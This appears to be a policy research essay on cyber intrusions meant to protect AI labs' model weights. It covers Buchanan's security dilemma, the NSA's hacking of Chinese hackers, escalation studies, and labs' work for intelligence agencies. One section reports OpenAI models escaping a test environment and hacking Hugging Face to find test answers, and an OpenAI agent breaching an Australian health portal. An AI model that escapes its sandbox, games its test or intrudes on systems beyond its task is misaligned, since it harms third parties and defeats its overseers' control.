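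A lab that joined could not use the programme openly against a foreign intelligence service, because the memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But the memorandum presumes that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* concludes that criminal groups with state support could be targets. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) includes economic espionage in its examples of relevant crimes. So a freelance gang that stole model weights and sold them to a government might well qualify as a target.

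A lab could help choose a target for an operation without hacking anyone. Approved companies may receive threat information that other firms have collected in the course of normal business, and use it to propose operations. That information could include indicators from the lab's hunt or its records of suspicious customers. This weakens the case for treating log searches as harmless. The search still touches only the lab's network, but a rival can no longer be sure that the results will be used only for defence. To reassure a rival, the lab could promise not to pass its data to companies in the programme, though the rival would find this hard to check.

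The government had until 11 October to write the programme's procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-October the government was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay the companies or protect them legally. Cooley doubts whether the anti-hacking law's exemption for government agencies covers a private firm acting for them. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Leonard Bailey (2026) expects big companies to stay away because the risks are so poorly defined. No frontier lab seems to have said it will take part.

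Even so, the programme could change how American companies look from abroad. Hardy (2026) reports in *Missed the Marque* that CNN has called the participants "cyber privateers", after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by another law firm, Steptoe, warns that operations against criminals could escalate the campaigns that rival states run with those criminals, and that companies could suffer the counter-attacks.

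A rival that caught one of these companies in its networks would learn little from the company's claim that it was only looking, because the memorandum's definition of a surveillance operation includes gathering information for later attacks. The definition also allows the operation to cause temporary disruption.

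## Why do defenders break into attackers' computers, and can the target tell why?

Governments break into foreign computers to steal secrets and prepare attacks, but also to protect their own networks. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that even defensive break-ins can cause trouble, because the target can rarely tell why the intruder came. If he is right, a break-in meant only to protect an AI lab's model weights could look like the start of an attack.

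### Buchanan's three steps

In a summary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan rests the argument on three ideas:

1. **Attackers have to get in early.** A state can build a missile at home and aim it when war comes. Hackers who want to do precise damage usually have to study the target system from inside, fit their code to it and sometimes test the code on a replica. A state that merely wants the option of attacking therefore has to break in long beforehand.
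2. **Defenders also gain from getting in.** Inside an attacker's network they can learn which servers the attacker uses, what its tools look like and whom it plans to hit next. Governments can even do this before anyone has attacked them.
3. **Every intrusion into an important network is threatening.** Hackers wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company. None of those attacks needed more access than a defensive break-in would.

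A state that is trying to avoid a war may still break into its rival's networks to prepare for one. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of Buchanan's book, retells the book's example of early intrusion. Early in the Obama administration, in an operation called Nitro Zeus, American hackers got into Iran's Fordow nuclear plant and the country's financial, transport and air defence systems. Washington wanted the option of an attack in case diplomacy failed.

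Armies rarely face this problem. A unit stationed on a rival's soil might defend its country better, because it could see an attack coming and stop it early, but the rival would call that an invasion whatever the unit's orders were. Buchanan considers a defensive break-in closer to spying, which governments expect of one another. But hackers can go from spying to doing damage much faster than most human spies can.

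### What a target can find out

Buchanan thinks states can't tell defensive break-ins from offensive ones, which rules out Jervis's best way of escaping the security dilemma. He reasons that often only the operator's intention makes an operation offensive or defensive, according to Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University and reviewed his book in a 2018 H-Diplo roundtable.

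Spies, saboteurs and defenders all begin by using a software flaw or a stolen password to get in, installing a hidden program they control, and mapping the network. Up to that point, the traces they leave may be identical. The defender then copies files about planned attacks, the spy copies other files, and the saboteur waits for an order to destroy something. A target that catches an intruder copying files can't rule out that sabotage would have followed, because the intruder's government may not have decided yet whether to order it, or may change its mind if relations get worse.

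According to The Washington Times (2025), Chinese investigators studied the timing of a hack, the intruders' keyboard inputs and their apparent mistakes, and said they had traced it to an NSA employee using the name "Amanda Ramirez". Such clues may show a target who the intruders were and how they worked, but not what their superiors wanted.

Chinese officials have tended to describe these break-ins by their worst possible consequences. In the South China Morning Post's *Beijing says it uncovered US National Security Agency operatives behind cyberattack*, an engineer at China's national computer virus centre says that intruders could use the infected devices as a "forward base" for further attacks. Later the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry warned that an attack there could disrupt communications, finance,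 power and transport, The Hacker News reported. These public accusations probably served to embarrass Washington, so officials may have been less alarmed in private.

A target may be just as unsure what the intruder can do. Kello points out that rivals traditionally had reliable information about each other's weapons, even when they doubted each other's intentions. With hacking, they know the other side has tools but not how powerful the tools are or where they are aimed. Buchanan considers this partial knowledge more dangerous than full knowledge or none.

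The target isn't completely in the dark, though. Buchanan expects its officials to consider how far they trust the intruding state, how much they fear hacking in general and how critical the network is. The last of these is a real clue to motive, because a defender has much more reason to be inside a hacking unit's computers than inside a power station's. Suppose a rival starts with a 0.5 chance that the other state is hostile, and that:

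- hostile states break into its hacking units with probability 0.9, and peaceful ones with probability 0.8
- hostile states break into its power grid with probability 0.6, and peaceful ones with probability 0.1.

By Bayes' rule, the rival's estimate should rise to only 0.53 if it finds an intruder in a hacking unit, but to 0.86 if it finds one in the grid. These numbers are invented, and Nitro Zeus suggests that 0.1 may be too low. But a defender that stays on the attackers' own machines gives the rival less reason to suspect the worst, if the rival can see that the defender went nowhere else.

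### How the NSA hacked its hackers

The best-known example of a defensive break-in comes from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The NSA called Chinese hacking of American networks BYZANTINE HADES, and one of the groups involved BYZANTINE CANDOR. This group was interested in the Defense Department, oil deals and current world politics. According to Parsons's *NSA Summaries*, a guide to the leaked documents, it emailed malware to its targets and stole more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors.

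The NSA's network defenders, in its Threat Operations Center, wanted to know more about the group. They asked Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that breaks into foreign networks, for "actionable intelligence" they could use to stop attacks. According to Buchanan, TAO first got into machines that the Chinese hackers used as stepping stones and watched them work from there. It then traced them back and broke into five of the computers they launched their operations from.

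The Washington Free Beacon reported that in late October 2009 the NSA got into a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) linked to the Chinese army's signals intelligence department. Parsons adds that the NSA believed one such machine belonged to the hacking team's leader, whom it code-named CUTEBOY. The agency collected enough to profile that person.

TAO found several things that a defender would want:

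- biographies of senior White House officials, government employees and staff of defence contractors, whom the group planned to target
- the source code of its tools, including new ones
- information about the software flaws it was exploiting
- data taken from its victims.

The NSA could feed this kind of information into an automated system that guarded American military and government networks. Once the system could recognize an attack, it could block the traffic, slow it down or send back an unexpected answer. It could also let the attackers believe they had succeeded when nothing had reached the target. By 2011 the NSA was using the system against 28 major categories of threat. In one case the defenders foresaw and stopped a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

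It isn't clear whether the warning in that case came from the five computers, or how many attacks the operation helped to stop. The success stories also come from the NSA's own internal documents, where the agency has reason to flatter itself. Knowing the attackers well did not keep them all out. Another NSA slide, undated, estimated that Chinese hackers had taken 50 terabytes of data and made more than 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems.

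The same access could serve purposes unrelated to defence. Parsons summarises a slide deck on how the NSA exploited other countries' hacking. TAO could collect whatever foreign hackers were stealing, take over computers they had already infected, or reuse their tools to develop its own faster. Another leaked document advertised intern projects, including ways to erase hard drives and destroy network cards. A Chinese officer who found TAO on the team leader's machine would have had good reason to fear these uses as well as better American defences.

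There is no public sign that any Chinese officer discovered the operation. It became widely known in January 2015, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published the documents, and the Free Beacon quotes a Chinese spokesman only on the charge that China had stolen military secrets. BYZANTINE CANDOR is good evidence that defenders gain from breaking in, but it can't show how a target reacts to discovering them.

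### The same operation on behalf of a lab

Nobody seems to have reported a case of defenders breaking into attackers' computers to protect an AI lab. American law normally forbids a lab from doing this, so in this scenario an intelligence agency breaks in and tells the lab what it finds. The table is an inference from what TAO found.

| On the thieves' computers | How it would help the lab | Other uses |
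|---|---|---|
| Names of employees they plan to target | The lab warns them and watches their accounts | Learning what the rival's spies most want to know |
| Source code of their tools | The lab sets its alarms to recognise them | Copying the tools for other attacks |
| Software flaws they exploit | The software's maker fixes them | Keeping the flaws secret and exploiting them |
| Stolen files | The lab learns whether its weights have left | Reading secrets taken from third countries |
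| Details about the thieves | The lab learns whether it faces a state or a gang | Recruiting or blackmailing the thieves |

Of what defenders could find on the attackers' computers, stolen files would probably matter most. The lab's own alarms might miss a slow, careful theft, but the thieves have to store what they steal somewhere. If a lab limits outbound data to 1 megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days. An agency that spotted the first pieces on the thieves' server after a week could warn the lab when more than 90% of the file had yet to be copied.

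The thieves' government would probably notice nothing at first. Then some of its attacks on the lab would fail, but that could just mean the lab had improved its security. If the government's technicians eventually found the hidden program, they could work out roughly when it arrived, what it could do and perhaps which files it had copied. They would not find the lab's request for help, because that would be in a classified file in another country.

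The officials who have to interpret the discovery may also not know that their own side started it. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, note that about 1.2 million people in the American government hold at least a top-secret clearance. Probably only a few dozen of them know everything their country and a given adversary are doing to each other. Healey and Jervis think the leaders of America's adversaries are often poorly informed too, because those leaders control their hackers less strictly. A minister who didn't know about the theft from the lab would think the American break-in was unprovoked.

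A government can get some of this information without breaking in. Buchanan writes that the United States intercepts a great deal of traffic through its partnerships with telecommunications companies, and that Canada has more than 200 sensors around the world that look for known and unknown threats. He suggests that countries without such access have to rely more on break-ins. So the United States may need break-ins less to protect its labs than China would to protect its own.

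### Is spying too useful to waste?

Jon Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, accepted in the H-Diplo roundtable that both attackers and defenders have reason to break in, but he doubted that this makes conflict more likely. His main argument was that an intruder risks more by attempting sabotage than by spying. Hackers who try to destroy something and fail reveal their methods and can no longer use them for spying, while hackers caught spying lose a source they can probably replace. An intruder with good access will therefore usually want to stay hidden and keep spying.

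Lindsay also thinks governments deliberately avoid escalation. Many use hacking because it lets them compete without provoking a military response, and victims have mostly answered with sanctions, restrained covert action or nothing. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace without starting a war. Constant spying during the Cold War may even have helped prevent escalation, because each side learned what the other cared about. On this view, governments may have to accept a lot of low-level hacking to avoid something worse.

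Buchanan replied that the evidence is mixed. He agreed that no state had answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but said that victims often think about hacking in military terms even when it does no damage. He gave two American examples:

- **Solar Sunrise.** In February 1998 the US Air Force detected a string of break-ins. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to deliver a crippling blow. The culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who were hacking for fun.
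- **Moonlight Maze.** In the late 1990s Russian spies collected huge amounts of material from unclassified American networks. The deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

Officials misidentified the intruders in Solar Sunrise, and a senior official described the spying in Moonlight Maze as war. These cases show that governments misread break-ins, but neither intruder was defending anything, so they don't show that governments misread defensive break-ins. Buchanan worries most about a misreading during a crisis, when officials are less calm.

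Solar Sunrise, the work of a few young hackers, helped to start a US military build-up, although it led to no fighting. Healey and Jervis say that the US military created its first cyber command in 1998 in response to that incident and to an alarming exercise the year before. The command began with about two dozen defenders, including Healey. Within two years it was also coordinating offensive operations, and it had 122 staff and a budget of $26 million.

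Lindsay's argument applies fairly well to a defensive break-in on behalf of a lab, since an agency that can watch the thieves plan their next theft would lose that valuable access by wrecking their server. But if the agency found a complete copy of the weights there, it might decide that deleting them was worth losing its access. That would work only if the thieves had no other copy, but an agency in a hurry might try anyway. The thieves' government would then have seen an intruder destroy data on a state computer, and could reasonably call it sabotage.

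### Who has the advantage?

Slayton objected that Buchanan too readily accepted the common view that hacking favours the attacker. She argued that the balance depends on who the adversaries are and what each is trying to do. For example, getting into an office network connected to the internet is much easier than getting into an air-gapped one in a hostile country. Buchanan agreed, and answered that he had never meant to say that attackers always have the advantage. He wrote that policymakers' belief in this advantage is what matters for the security dilemma. Slayton accepts that these beliefs create the dilemma, but she points out that military commands and security companies also gain from spreading them.

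The main example in Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers had to understand both the centrifuges and the computers that controlled them, and much of that knowledge was not on any computer.

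Her distinction helps explain why labs are so exposed to theft. Weight thieves only have to reach a file and copy it, which is easier than making a machine behave in a particular way. A rival that wanted to ruin a lab's training run unnoticed would have a harder job. Slayton also says that well-managed organisations can shift the costs toward the attacker, so a lab that protects itself better should reduce the need for anyone to break into foreign computers.

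Slayton also criticised Buchanan's definition of the problem because states rarely break into networks just to protect their own. They also want military, political and economic advantages. Stuxnet, for example, was partly an alternative to bombing Iran. A target should therefore expect an intruder to have several motives. Even an agency that broke into a rival's network because a lab had asked for help would be unlikely to ignore a file about the rival's submarines.

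### Hackers who don't work for a state

Nina Kollars, then at Franklin & Marshall College, complained that Buchanan's book is almost entirely about states. Skilled hackers move between governments, companies and their own projects, and the introduction to the roundtable mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army by day and for themselves in the evening. Kollars argued that a target may therefore not know whether a foreign state ordered a break-in, encouraged it or merely benefited from it, an uncertainty that the security dilemma leaves out.

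Buchanan welcomed more work on the subject but was less impressed by what individuals can do. He said that only states can use telephone companies or a national firewall as weapons. He was more interested in private researchers' ability to expose operations, since many of the cases in his book became public through them.

Kollars's criticism matters more for AI labs than it did for the cases in the book, because labs are companies. If a lab's staff, perhaps including former NSA employees, broke into a foreign server, the server's owner would have to decide whether the US government was behind it. Kollars thinks this doubt could make a state hold back. It could also help an aggressive state hide behind private hackers. The US memorandum of August 2026, which lets approved companies hack criminal groups under government control, gives rivals more reason to assume that a company is acting for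 the state.

Vladimir Putin seems to have made this assumption about an act that had nothing to do with state hacking. In 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies that embarrassed people close to him. According to American intelligence agencies, Putin was convinced that the United States had arranged it. Healey and Jervis cite this belief as one reason he interfered in the American election that year.

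### Do break-ins lead to escalation?

Most of the evidence from war games, surveys and the historical record suggests that hacking between states rarely leads to armed force, but hardly any of it deals with hidden intruders who have done no damage.

In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Jacquelyn Schneider studies the war games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders faced an international crisis and could use any instrument of national power to resolve it. The adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied between games. Schneider found the players surprisingly reluctant to use cyber weapons. Lindsay reports that they considered these weapons too provocative early in a crisis and later preferred conventional weapons, which they expected to work better.

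The finding supports Lindsay's view that governments hold back, but it also lends some support to Buchanan. If American officials think launching a cyber operation is provocative, they may well feel provoked when they find someone else's. The players were all on the American side, so the games can't show how Chinese or Russian officials would behave.

In a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, Americans thought the same destruction of a power plant was less serious when a cyberattack caused it than when a conventional attack did, and they were less willing to answer with force. Healey and Jervis conclude that an adversary may be more tempted to try a destructive cyberattack if it believes Americans will tolerate one. The experiment asked ordinary citizens about visible destruction, whereas officials who discover a hidden program in a military network have to guess what it might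 do.

Drawing on simulations and surveys, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano (2019) conclude in *What do we know about cyber escalation* that cyber operations don't make leaders more likely to use military force, and that they offer a useful way out of a crisis. *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology*, a later book chapter, cites their finding that players chose cyber responses to calm a conflict more often than not. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, is sceptical, arguing that nobody has direct experience of cyber operations serving this purpose in a real crisis. It also thinks the reversibility of cyber operations, which many people see as their main strength, is a drawback in a crisis.

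In a larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players took part in the same war game about a nuclear crisis. Some groups had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some had a weakness in their own. Fear of being hacked did not push players to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who trusted their own secret access too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This danger begins with an overconfident intruder, unlike the one Buchanan describes, which begins with a frightened target.

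Hacking has also rarely led to violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computers. He expected Iran not to respond violently, and it didn't. Healey and Jervis found one main public case of a military response to hacking, an Israeli air strike on a building used by Hamas hackers. Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave enough warning for the building to be empty.

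Healey and Jervis nevertheless think that this calm depends on the circumstances of the past few decades. They describe four ways in which cyber operations can affect a conflict:

| Mechanism | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relations are fairly peaceful, or both sides want to limit the conflict | Hacking gives leaders a way to respond without killing anyone |
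| Spark | Hacking has been growing more aggressive for years | A reckless or mistaken operation sets off a crisis |
| Pull out the big guns | A serious crisis begins for other reasons | States take risks with hacking that they would normally avoid |
| Escalation inversion | War looks likely | Each side is tempted to strike first, before the other can |

Healey and Jervis support their warning with a long-term trend. The American military's central force for cyber operations had no personnel in 1988, 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Other countries built commands too, and operations that once seemed risky became routine. Part of this growth surely reflects more of the world being online, but Healey and Jervis also point to direct reactions, such as Iran's rush to build up its hacking forces after Stuxnet.

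Healey and Jervis suggest that cyber conflict may be "quintuply dangerous", beyond the "doubly dangerous" world of Jervis's original theory, because many states and private groups take part, they use their tools constantly instead of storing them, and even experts don't fully understand the networks involved. This argument about risk can't be tested against a major cyber war, because there hasn't been one, but it fits the evidence better than a simple claim that hacking does or doesn't escalate.

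The timing of a break-in that protects a lab would therefore matter a great deal. In a quiet year, the thieves' government would probably remove the hidden program, complain, or respond with a break-in of its own. During a crisis over Taiwan, it might see the same program on the same computer as the first move in a war. A program installed in the quiet year could still be there when the crisis began.

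### What AI changes

The war games and surveys all predate AI systems that can carry out much of a break-in on their own. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, argue that cyber operations stayed below the level of armed conflict largely because of human limits. Analysts could study only so many targets, and a team could run only so many campaigns at once. Fast operations tended to be weak or hard to control. Ukraine recovered quickly from the cyberattacks that accompanied Russia's 2022 invasion.

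Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to remove these limits. Their measure compares the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If AI agents can damage systems faster than people can repair them, effects that used to be temporary become permanent in practice. They focus mainly on large-scale attacks, but faster operations would also affect each part of Buchanan's argument.

Attackers may have less need to break in years before they attack if AI can write a tool for a particular system soon after getting inside. That could mean fewer long-term intruders in power grids. But break-ins also take less effort, and states may decide to keep a foothold everywhere just in case.

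Much of the value of BYZANTINE CANDOR came from learning what the Chinese tools looked like. If thieves use AI to write new malware for every target, that knowledge can become useless within days, so defenders would get less out of a single intrusion. Lists of future targets and stolen files would still help. But to keep up with the tools, a defender would have to stay on the thieves' computers all the time, which looks more threatening than a short intrusion.

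AI also weakens Lindsay's reason for restraint, because an intruder that can easily get back in has less to lose by doing damage. Suppose access to a rival's network yields 10 units of intelligence a month and takes six months to replace. Using it for an attack then sacrifices 60 units, so an attack worth 30 isn't worthwhile. If AI can restore the access in a week, the loss falls to a little over 2 units, and the attack looks attractive. The numbers are made up, but the direction seems right.

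The target would have less evidence. The clues that Chinese investigators reportedly used against the NSA, such as working times and human mistakes, mean little if software does the work around the clock. AI can also help investigators by quickly taking a hidden program apart and listing everything it can do, but many of those abilities would suit an attacker as well as a defender.

Orders given in calmer times may also do more harm in a crisis. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy followed its standard procedure and used depth charges against nuclear-armed Soviet submarines. Healey and Jervis fear that hacking teams will have even more freedom in the next such crisis than those Navy captains had. An AI agent with standing instructions to follow stolen weights from server to server could even enter a military network while the two governments were trying to calm things down.

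## Does a lab's work for intelligence agencies change how its security is read?

A rival that can't tell what a security measure is for may judge it by the organisation behind it. If a lab also helps a spy agency break into foreign networks, the rival has some reason to distrust even the lab's protective measures. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was giving the NSA this kind of help. There is little public evidence of how foreign governments reacted. Chinese officials and scholars have commented mainly on what American models can do and who may use them, and rarely on how labs protect them.

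### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

The work involves Claude Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and exploit them with little human help. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for public release. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, about 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers do. Twelve days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was also using the model.

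In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources expected the model to help the agency get into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with live operations.

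Almost everything known about the arrangement comes from people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| Mythos found flaws in classified American systems during a test | An unnamed US official, and Senator Mark Warner at a hearing |
| The NSA uses Mythos to test American military networks | Unnamed officials |
| The NSA uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks | Unnamed officials |
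| About six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | Unnamed people familiar with the arrangement |
| Those engineers take part in live operations | Nobody |

The officials told the *New York Times* in August that the NSA's use of Mythos was experimental, and named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the countries whose networks it was examining. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) noted on 6 June that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had confirmed the arrangement, and neither seems to have confirmed it since.

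The defensive work is better documented. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) that a US official confirmed the test on classified systems. The Chinese journalist 赵, citing the Associated Press, reports in *数小时揪出美情报系统漏洞！Anthropic的“Mythos”模型展现强大网络攻防能力* that Anthropic ran the test jointly with American intelligence agencies and that Mythos found the flaws within hours. The test was part of Project Glasswing, so Anthropic's program for defenders also involved working with intelligence agencies.

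The NSA, which both attacks and defends, had Mythos before CISA, the civilian agency that only defends. CISA got full access to the preview version around 10 June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Because the NSA also has important networks of its own to protect, and access was chaotic that month, this order doesn't establish that Washington cared more about attack, though a suspicious observer could conclude that. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that some NSA staff soon lost the newer version.

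Anthropic has since presented its cyber work as defence. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a "Cyber Mission", which offers models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also scans open-source software for flaws free of charge.

Anthropic is open about wanting to help with national security. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said on the Stanford podcast episode *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from the Freeman Spogli Institute, that part of his job is getting the best technology to the American government and its closest allies. He said officials had asked how to make AI agents behave like "the most professional intelligence or defense officials".

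An engineer at a water company and an engineer at the NSA might do similar work, fitting the same model to a customer's needs. An outsider would therefore have to judge the work mainly by who the customer is.

### Other labs' contracts

Other labs work for the American military too. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors. OpenAI made a deal and added safety clauses to it after a public backlash. Officials told the *New York Times* that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

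This quarrel should do little to reassure Beijing that Anthropic is independent of the state. Neither of the company's two conditions would stop the NSA from using Mythos to break into a Chinese ministry. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Pentagon's ban did not apply to the NSA's work.

Government contracts cover very different kinds of work. Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI as Chhabra does at Anthropic, told the podcast that the military could use AI for personnel, health care, logistics and audits. By contrast, Maven, a Pentagon system that used Anthropic's tools until the ban, analyses intelligence and suggests targets for air strikes. A rival that knows only that a lab has a defence contract can't tell what work it involves. The presence of lab staff inside an agency that hacks foreign networks is much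 stronger evidence that the lab is involved in intelligence gathering.

Some ties don't depend on contracts. Baker was acting under-secretary of defense for policy, and Chhabra coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition with China. Kot counts military veterans among a firm's ties to the state. Neither Baker nor Chhabra is one, but Chinese analysts could reasonably give their government posts similar weight, especially because Chhabra has spoken of helping to impose the first export controls on China.

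### When a lab's own AI breaks in

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone ordering them to. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a closed environment. The models found a flaw in the environment, escaped, and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Baker described the incident as reward hacking, in which a model pursues its goal by means that its developers didn't intend.

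The previous month, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both victims were in friendly countries, and OpenAI eventually admitted responsibility. Suppose instead that an AI agent had entered a server at a Chinese ministry. Investigators there could see where it came from, how it got in and what it copied, but spies would leave the same traces. Whether the break-in was an accident depends on the agent's instructions, which are recorded on the lab's computers. The files it targeted may offer a clue, since few spy agencies would hack a company for the answers to an AI test.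 But if the agent's task had been to find data on Chinese energy use, it would have copied the same files a spy would want.

Hugging Face ran into a similar problem while defending itself. It asked frontier models from other companies to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the request because the providers couldn't distinguish launching an attack from responding to one. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A foreign ministry that sees only the traffic will find the distinction even harder to make, because it has less information than a provider has about its own customer.

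A lab's explanation that its agent acted without authorization might not help, because a government caught spying could give the same excuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival finds ten break-ins by American AI agents, of which two are accidents and eight are operations. If the US government admits to four of the operations and calls the other four accidents, the rival hears six claims of an accident, two of them true. Real accidents make the false excuse more believable. The rival would be especially reluctant to believe a lab whose engineers were reportedly adapting its models for the NSA.

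### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

The most senior Chinese official to comment is Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In an official journal on 13 September 2026, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI is making it much easier to find flaws and write malware. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen thinks this seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure but gave no example of an attack.

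Only one of the six risks in Chen's article comes close to lab security. Chen accuses certain countries of invoking national security to justify export blacklists, technology controls and closed-source ecosystems that hold other countries back. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves, so Chen seems to see secrecy about weights partly as a way to preserve a monopoly. This reflects a fear of being left behind more than of being spied on. Another of the six risks is that foreign spy agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, but Chen doesn't name the NSA or mention labs' guards and vetting in the list.

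In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) objects to the restrictions on who may use Mythos, describing the limited release as an "exclusive AI club" that includes the American and British governments and shuts out most countries. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western researchers link to Chen's ministry. The essay doesn't mention the NSA's engineers, but readers can infer little from that because it appeared on 4 June, within days of the *Financial Times* report.

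The Chinese trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) took a kinder view of the same restrictions. It reported on 17 April that people in the industry were comparing Mythos to a nuclear weapon, but it described the limited release as putting defence first and keeping the model away from hackers. Two days later, Axios first reported that the NSA was using Mythos. This timing doesn't show that the NSA news turned Chinese opinion, since an industry newspaper and a security think tank could easily have disagreed anyway.

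Some Chinese officials have been privately discussing arms control for AI, according to the *New York Times* article. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that they see a capability gap that may favour the United States. That gap again concerns what the models can do.

The Russian security site SecurityLab retold the American reporting under a harsher headline. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, explains that the NSA uses Mythos both to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones. The full headline mentions only the foreign networks and adds that the tests are secret.

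It is unclear whether any Chinese official has publicly answered the *Financial Times* report. Chinese officials seem to have said even less about American labs' vetting or guarded buildings. Just Security expects China and Russia to fear that the United States will use frontier models to hack them. That is plausible, but it is an American prediction of what they will think.

### Two identical buildings

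Suppose that two American labs build the same air-gapped facility, with the same guards. One lab has a publicly known contract to help the NSA with hacking, and the other has no intelligence work. The five questions for judging a measure then give these answers:

| Question | Lab without intelligence work | Lab with an NSA contract |
|---|---|---|
| Whose system does the facility touch? | The lab's | The lab's |
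| What access does it gain? | None | None |
| Could that access do damage? | No, as there is none | No, though the NSA may use a model trained there to attack |
| Who carries it out? | Company staff, perhaps vetted with government help | Company staff, some of whom may also work with the NSA |
| What can a rival see? | A guarded building that uses a lot of power | The same building, and news of the contract |

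The security at the two facilities is equally defensive, but the contract changes what a rival thinks it protects. The rival could reasonably believe that the guards at the second facility are protecting a future hacking tool, and it can't look inside to check. That belief might still be wrong, because the NSA would probably run its copy of the model on its own classified network, and the lab's building might have no part in any operation.

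A lab with no visible intelligence contract can't offer much certainty. It could have a secret contract or sign one next year, and the government could try to take its model without one. A visible contract therefore raises suspicion more than the lack of one lowers it.

An intelligence contract should matter most for security measures that already involve an agency. A limit on outbound data works the same way whatever else the lab does, but the agency that helps vet employees' foreign contacts may also be using the lab's model to break into foreign networks. The NSA also has a protective role. According to the NSA (2026), its AI security centre joined other agencies in October in advising organisations how to handle AI incidents. When NSA officials visit a lab, they may have come to protect the model or to get help using it, and an outsider would struggle to tell which unless the lab kept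 the two kinds of work visibly separate.

### Would Beijing suspect any American lab?

A lab's intelligence contracts may do little to change how a rival reads its security if the rival already assumes that every American lab helps the NSA. A good deal of evidence supports that assumption. The agency wants access to "all" AI models and has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Washington's June order on foreign users showed that the government could control even a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court. Chen also listed OpenAI's model beside Anthropic's, although no similar report seems to have placed OpenAI's engineers inside the NSA.

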